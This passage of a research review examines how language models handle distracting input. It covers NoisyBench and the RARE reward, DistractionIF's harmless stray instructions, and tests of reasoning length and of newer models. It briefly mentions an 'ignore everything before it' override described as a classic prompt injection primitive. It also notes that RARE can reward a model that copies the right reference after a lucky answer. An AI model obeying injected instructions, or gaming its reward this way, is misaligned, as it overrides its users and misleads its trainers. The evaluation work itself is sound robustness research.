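The three answers may make an outcome reward look worse than it is. Distracted reasoning sometimes leads to a right answer, but it should lead to wrong answers more often, and those get a negative advantage.

Suppose that half of a model's answers use sound reasoning and are right 90% of the time, while the other half are distracted and right 50% of the time. With many answers per question, the outcome reward gives sound answers an average advantage of 0.44 and distracted answers −0.44. If every sound answer also earns the extra point and no distracted answer does, these averages become 0.86 and −0.86. In this example, the outcome reward alone already discourages distraction, and the extra point roughly doubles that pressure.

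The extra point can also provide feedback when the outcome reward provides none. Lee and colleagues had the model write only three answers per question. If the model is right 90% of the time, all three answers get the same outcome reward for about 73% of questions, and the model learns nothing from them. With RARE, three correct answers could still get different rewards, such as 2, 2 and 1. Part of RARE's benefit may therefore come from more frequent feedback, regardless of what the extra point rewards.

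### What RL did in NoisyBench

The researchers trained the same three models on NoisyInstruct, once with the outcome reward alone and once with RARE added. The table gives the change in each model's average compared with the same model under the same noise without training. All the figures are calculated from the separate test scores. With random documents, RARE's gain is 25% for Qwen3-4B, as corrected above, and 110% for the DeepSeek model, which was reported as 106%.

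| Model | Distractor | Outcome reward, harmonic | RARE, harmonic | Outcome reward, arithmetic | RARE, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random documents | +7% | +25% | +2% | +9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Old chats | +13% | +17% | +5% | +10% |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard negatives | +28% | +36% | +19% | +25% |
| DeepSeek 8B | Random documents | +68% | +110% | +18% | +25% |
| DeepSeek 8B | Old chats | −6% | +15% | −5% | +4% |
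| DeepSeek 8B | Hard negatives | +271% | +306% | +48% | +58% |
| Qwen3-30B | Random documents | +2% | +5% | +1% | +4% |
| Qwen3-30B | Old chats | +2% | +2% | +3% | +4% |
| Qwen3-30B | Hard negatives | +2% | +7% | +1% | +5% |

RL with only an outcome reward improved both averages in eight of the nine settings. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract, which lists the method among those that "fail to ensure robustness". The ICLR version by Lee and colleagues repeats the claim. The introduction calls the improvement marginal, which is closer to the results but understates the two smaller models' gains with hard negatives.

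RARE did better than the outcome reward in all nine settings, by either average. Across all tests and settings, the outcome reward raised scores by an average of 3.3 points and RARE by 5.6, so the outcome reward alone achieved about three-fifths of RARE's gain.

The benefit was small for Qwen3-30B, the largest of the three models. RARE raised the model's harmonic mean by 2% to 7% and beat the outcome reward by less than 2 points on the arithmetic mean. The paper does not report how much results vary between training runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

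#### Better answers or better robustness?

"Failing to ensure robustness" could mean that the models still lose accuracy when distractors appear. By that standard, RARE also falls short. The comparison is possible for the DeepSeek model, whose untrained scores agree throughout the paper. These are its arithmetic means:

| Distractor | Untrained, clean | Untrained, noisy | Outcome reward, noisy | RARE, noisy |
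|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 48.5 | 36.2 | 42.6 | 45.2 |
| Old chats | 48.5 | 37.2 | 35.2 | 38.9 |
| Hard negatives | 48.5 | 26.8 | 39.7 | 42.4 |

RARE recovered nearly three-quarters of the accuracy lost to random documents and hard negatives, but only about 15% of the accuracy lost to old chats.

Even these figures may overstate the gain in robustness, because RARE also raised scores on clean questions. Lee and colleagues present this as a sign that the training transfers to ordinary inputs.

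#### Did the models learn to find the right source?

The researchers attribute RARE's success to its effect on reasoning. During training, the share of distracted chains of thought fell while the outcome rewards rose. This fits their explanation, but they don't describe how they identified distracted chains. They also cite an appendix as evidence that models trained with the outcome reward often earn rewards without filtering out noise. But the only example there from such a model is a wrong answer to a physics question, which would have earned no reward for correctness. The example also contains no visible distractor.

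The separate test scores also cast doubt on whether the models mainly learned to find the right source. If they had, RARE should have helped most on the three document tests, which contain sources to find. Compared with the outcome reward alone, it added an average of 1.9 points on those tests and 2.4 on the other eight. The models may have learned a more general habit of ignoring irrelevant text, or they may have benefited from more frequent feedback. Replacing RARE with an extra reward for something unrelated to distraction, such as a clear layout, would help separate these explanations.

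RARE also doesn't check whether the model used the information it cited. A model would earn the full reward even if it followed a distractor, reached the right answer by luck and then copied out the correct reference. In the printed RARE example, the marked section only restates the calculation above it. Requiring the reference before the reasoning would make this less likely, though the model could still ignore what it had copied.

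#### What RARE needs

To use RARE, a developer has to know the correct source for each training question. Some document questions come with one, but most maths or coding questions don't. Lee and colleagues used the hints in NoisyInstruct as the missing sources. A language model wrote these hints, and one printed example, for a problem about two tangent lines, explains nearly the whole method and leaves only the final calculation. Learning to recognise such a thorough hint may be easier than learning to find one useful sentence in a real search result.

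Half of the example types in NoisyInstruct contain no hint, and the paper doesn't explain how RARE scores a model's reference for them. This omission matters because a model should also learn to report when nothing in the input is useful, and in NoisyBench nothing usually is, except in the document tests.

The judge requires extra compute and can make errors. In the training runs for the two smaller models, half of the eight GPUs ran the judge, which the paper identifies as gpt-oss-20b in one place and gpt-oss-120b in another. If the judge accepts a fluent but useless passage as a match, training will reinforce that passage. Running the finished model requires neither the judge nor the known source, so the extra compute is needed only during training.

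A reward can also target distraction without a known source. Su and colleagues used GRPO with a checklist-based reward to train models to resist stray instructions, and report gains of up to 15.5%. This approach works when developers plant the distractors themselves and know what obeying one would look like. It is harder to apply to ordinary irrelevant text, because such text can mislead a model without leaving an obvious trace in the answer.

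## Do larger models and longer reasoning solve the problem?

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models or longer reasoning overcome distractors. RL helped Qwen3-30B, the largest of the three models trained in the NoisyBench study, much less than it helped the two smaller ones. This could mean that larger models are already hard to distract, in which case developers could wait for better models. Larger models do resist irrelevant facts better up to a point, but in one family they were more likely to obey stray instructions. Longer chains of thought often go with lower accuracy on noisy inputs, though the length itself may not be the cause.

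### Larger models and irrelevant facts

Lee and colleagues ran NoisyBench on six Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. The larger models generally lost less accuracy to distractors, and the pattern was similar for random documents, old chats and hard negatives. But the only large improvement came between 4 and 8 billion weights, and the 14B and 32B models scored almost the same. Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models cost much more to train and run but gain little robustness.

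They show these results in a chart without listing the scores. If they used the harmonic mean here too, it may exaggerate how weak the smallest models are, because those models are the most likely to have scores near zero.

The main NoisyBench results also suggest that a more capable model isn't necessarily more robust. By the arithmetic mean, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2 on clean inputs and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73.3. Yet Pro lost 29% of its score to hard negatives, while Flash lost 26%, and the two models' losses were within a percentage point of each other for both random documents and old chats. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B each lost about 36% to hard negatives, although Qwen3-30B has more than seven times as many weights. It uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, so the difference in capacity is smaller than that. Closed models were more robust than most open ones in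 GSM-Noise, but the developers of the closed models don't publish their sizes.

### Larger models and stray instructions

Su and colleagues found the opposite trend with DistractionIF, their test of harmless text that looks like an instruction. In one item, the model has to extract names, places and times from an email about a failed server. Notes in the email ask colleagues to wrap text every 15 characters, follow a Python style guide and number the key points in a weekly report. The model should not act on these notes.

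With reasoning switched off, the smallest Qwen3 model, at 0.6B, passed 66.0% of the items. The largest, at 235B, passed only 37.6%. This drop of 28 points is probably the basis for the "up to 30 points" in the abstract. Qwen3-8B averaged 59.1% before extra training, so most of the decline seems to happen above that size. Scores fell in all three formats that the researchers tried:

- the instruction and the document in one message
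- the document first and the instruction in a later message
- the instruction in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions

Su and colleagues describe the trend as consistent across a broad range of models, but they demonstrate it only within the Qwen3 family. Those models also differ in design as well as size. The largest use a mixture of experts, which activates only part of the weights for each token, while most of the smaller ones use all their weights for every token. Leading closed models generally did better than the open ones, though none was fully robust.

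The test also lacks a version of each item without the stray notes. Some notes ask for things a model might do anyway, such as using a numbered list, Markdown headings or formal language. A large model that often writes numbered lists could fail the email item even if the note had no effect on it. Running the same tasks without the notes would show how often this happens. These failures probably don't explain the whole decline, since other notes ask for a poem or for text without punctuation.

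A few of the notes are also close to attacks. One type is an instruction to ignore everything before it, which the researchers call "a classic prompt injection primitive".

#### The perplexity analysis

Su and colleagues argue that larger models treat stray notes as real instructions because obeying them seems more natural to those models. To test this, they took 131 items that Qwen3-235B had failed badly. For each item, they compared that model's distracted answer with a correct answer from Gemini 3 Pro, and measured how well six smaller Qwen3 models could predict each one. The measure was perplexity:

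$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

$N$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to token $i$. A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. The last column divides the second average by the first.

| Model | Correct answers | Distracted answers | Ratio |
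|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.33 | 11.96 | 2.24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.98 | 15.27 | 2.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.85 | 8.77 | 1.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.00 | 5.80 | 1.45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.37 | 4.46 | 1.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.85 | 3.69 | 1.29 |

The distracted answers were harder to predict than the correct ones for every model, but the difference was much smaller for the larger models. The researchers conclude that following the task becomes less distinct from following the noise as models get larger.

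Writing style is a simpler explanation for part of this pattern. All the distracted answers came from the largest Qwen3 model, which has 235B parameters, and all the correct ones came from a Google model. A 32B Qwen3 model probably writes more like the 235B model than a 0.6B model does, so the 235B model's answers would be easier for it to predict even if they contained no distraction. Comparing the two models' answers to clean inputs would show how much of the trend comes from style.

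The models' own answers had average perplexities between 1.5 and 1.8, lower than either kind of answer in the table. Neither kind is therefore typical of what these models would write, so the ratio is indirect evidence of how they behave.

#### What RL changed

Su and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,000 new items in the single-message format. Each answer's reward was the share of five criteria it met: doing the task, resisting each of the three notes and keeping the right format. This gives partial credit, whereas the test requires all five.

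| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | 54.0% | 66.0% |
| Document first, instruction later | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 60.0% | 75.5% |
| IFEval (following real instructions) | 82.1% | 83.0% |

The "15.5%" in the abstract is the gain in percentage points for the system-prompt format. The average gain across the three formats was 10.1 points, which brought the model to 69.3%, about 3 points above the untrained 0.6B model. A model could resist stray notes by becoming worse at following instructions in general, but the IFEval score shows that this model did not become worse.

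RL improved the scores substantially but raised the perplexity ratio, which was supposed to explain them, only from 1.45 to 1.51. That is still well below the untrained 4B model's ratio of 1.81.

Su and colleagues did not test prompting or SFT, so their results don't show that RL is the best remedy. A one-sentence instruction to treat everything in the document as text to process might have achieved some of the same gain. SFT on the correct answers would also have been easy to try, since every item comes with one. They trained only the 8B model, not the larger ones that did worst, and the training items came from the same procedure as the test items.

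### Why the two trends can both hold

The trends are likely opposite because the two kinds of noise test different skills. A difference between model families can't explain them, since Lee et al. and Su et al. both tested Qwen3 models.

Larger models are usually better at ignoring irrelevant facts because they understand questions better and can work out which facts have no bearing on them. Ignoring a stray instruction requires a model to keep track of who gave it and whom it was meant for. A small model may ignore a casual remark in an email simply because it fails to recognise the remark as a request. A larger model is more likely to recognise the request, and it has been trained to do what people ask. Better understanding can therefore lead to more errors, unless the model also learns that only the user's instructions count.

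Neither group tested this explanation directly. A direct test would ask each model to list the requests in a document, then check which ones it obeys when it does the task. If small models missed most of the requests and large models found them but obeyed them anyway, the explanation would be right.

### Longer reasoning

In DistractionIF, turning on reasoning lowered the scores of the dense Qwen3 models, which go up to 32B parameters, but raised the scores of the three mixture-of-experts models, which have 30B, 80B and 235B. Su and colleagues could not determine whether size or design caused the difference, because there were no dense and mixture-of-experts models of equal size to compare.

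Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked at the length of reasoning more closely. They wrote very easy counting questions whose answer was always 2, such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange. They then inserted one to five distractors between the description and the question. These were either sentences with irrelevant probabilities or pieces of Python code.

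They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the first, they told the model how much to reason, with phrases such as "think harder" and usually a limit on the number of tokens. In the second, they let the model choose. They collected five answers to each question, sorted them from shortest to longest, and compared the accuracy of all the shortest answers, all the second shortest and so on. These are the results with irrelevant probabilities:

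| Model | Told how much to reason | Answers sorted by length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Similar fall |
| DeepSeek R1 | No comparable fall | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| OpenAI o3 | Stable | Slight fall |

With Python code as the distractor, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% when it was told to reason for longer, but o3's improved. In the chains of thought that the researchers read, models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and tried to use every number in the input.

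The effect does not appear on every noisy test. Accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on GSM-IC, the maths problems written by Shi and colleagues. Gema and colleagues designed their own questions to expose failures, so their results show that models can be more distracted when they reason for longer, but not how often this happens.

In another of their tests, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were by far the best predictor. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress as it reasoned for longer, and its predictions got worse. With 16 examples of students and their grades, its predictions continued to follow hours of study. Sleep and stress are weak evidence rather than pure noise, but prompting prevented much of the harm from longer reasoning in this test.

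Lee and colleagues repeated the sorting test on four parts of NoisyBench. On clean inputs, longer answers were less accurate for BBQ and the reasoning puzzles, but more accurate for Musique and the retail tasks. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on all four parts and for every model tested. The distractors also made the answers longer overall.

*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared six reasoning models with paired non-reasoning models after adding irrelevant but meaningful details to 506 images. Each reasoning model kept a smaller share of its accuracy on the original images than its non-reasoning pair did. For example, the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B kept 98.6% of its accuracy, while the reasoning version kept 95.3%.

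#### Does the length cause the errors?

Harder questions tend to produce both longer reasoning and more errors, so simply comparing long and short answers would be misleading. Sorting the five answers to each question by length largely avoids this problem, because every question contributes one answer to each length group.

But the sorting can't separate the effect of length from the effect of confusion. An attempt that goes wrong early may run long because the model keeps running into contradictions and trying to resolve them. Suppose that a distractor misleads a model in 20% of its attempts. Those attempts are right 30% of the time and always run longer than the others, which are right 90% of the time. At least one of five attempts is then misled for about 67% of questions ($1 - 0.8^5$). The accuracy of the longest answers is

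$$0.67 \times 30\% + 0.33 \times 90\% \approx 50\%,$$

while the shortest answers are right about 90% of the time. Accuracy falls by 40 points from the shortest to the longest, as it did for DeepSeek R1, even though the extra reasoning did no harm at all.

The results for DeepSeek R1 fit this explanation, because its accuracy did not fall in the same way when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves. The results for Claude Opus 4 are better evidence that length can cause errors, since its accuracy fell in both versions of the test. But telling a model to "think harder" about a trivial question may suggest that the question is difficult. A cleaner experiment would stop the same chain of thought at several points and make the model answer each time. If the answers changed from right to wrong as the chain went on, the extra reasoning would be causing the errors.

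A shorter limit on reasoning therefore won't necessarily make a model more robust. It might prevent some distracted attempts from going further wrong, but it could also cut off attempts that would have recovered.

### Tests of newer models

The models in NoisyBench date from 2025, so their scores can't represent current systems. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested eight models, including the more recent GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words, such as random five-letter strings, before questions from four existing tests. They turned reasoning off where possible and otherwise set it to the lowest level.

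Average accuracy hardly changed in most cases. For GPT-5.5, it never moved by more than 0.9 points on any of the four tests. But the average concealed changes in both directions on individual questions. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in a model's accuracy on question $i$ when the meaningless text is added, the average size of the change over $N$ questions is

$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|.$$

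Suppose that accuracy rises from 60% to 80% on one question and falls from 80% to 60% on another. The average change is zero, but the instability is 20 points. The researchers also report the average loss on the tenth of questions where the model lost most. They had each model answer every question 20 times with the added text and 20 times without it, then subtracted an estimate of how much the scores would vary by chance. These are the results for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning:

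| Model | Clean accuracy | Average change | Instability | Loss on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
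| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-5.5 was the most stable model on this test, but newer models were not consistently more stable. GPT-5.4 lost more on its worst questions than the older GPT-4.1 did. The affected questions also differed from model to model, with no correlation on average, so testing one model doesn't show which questions will be fragile for another.

These small average changes don't necessarily contradict NoisyBench. Both studies tested gpt-oss-120b on the science test GPQA. Random documents lowered its score by 2.9 points in NoisyBench, and made-up words lowered it by 2.1 points here. Much of the model's larger average loss in NoisyBench came from other tasks. For example, random documents lowered its score on the survival-instinct test from 84.7 to 49.5. A model can therefore look robust on exam questions and still be easy to distract on other tasks.

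Zhang, Koyejo and Yang also found that instability tended to grow with the length of the added text, and that more reasoning partly reduced it. The second finding is encouraging because they set the amount of reasoning themselves instead of sorting finished answers by length. But all their added text was random, including the web pages and unrelated questions and answers. They didn't test hard negatives, which did the most damage in NoisyBench, so their results don't show that newer models can handle the passages a good search system returns by mistake.

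A brief search found only one distractor test of a model from the second half of 2026, run by the model's own developers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base (2026)* describes a model with 80 billion weights that has not yet been trained as a chatbot. Documents that did not contain the answer lowered its scores on factual questions by 30–40%, compared with giving it no documents. This happened even though adding long artificial texts to its training had improved its results on standard tests of long inputs.

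The prompt may have made the drop larger, because each of its four worked examples included documents that supported the answer. This encouraged the model to look for an answer in the documents for the final question too. Training on questions with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%. A large recent model can therefore still benefit from noisy training examples, provided its accuracy on clean inputs does not fall.
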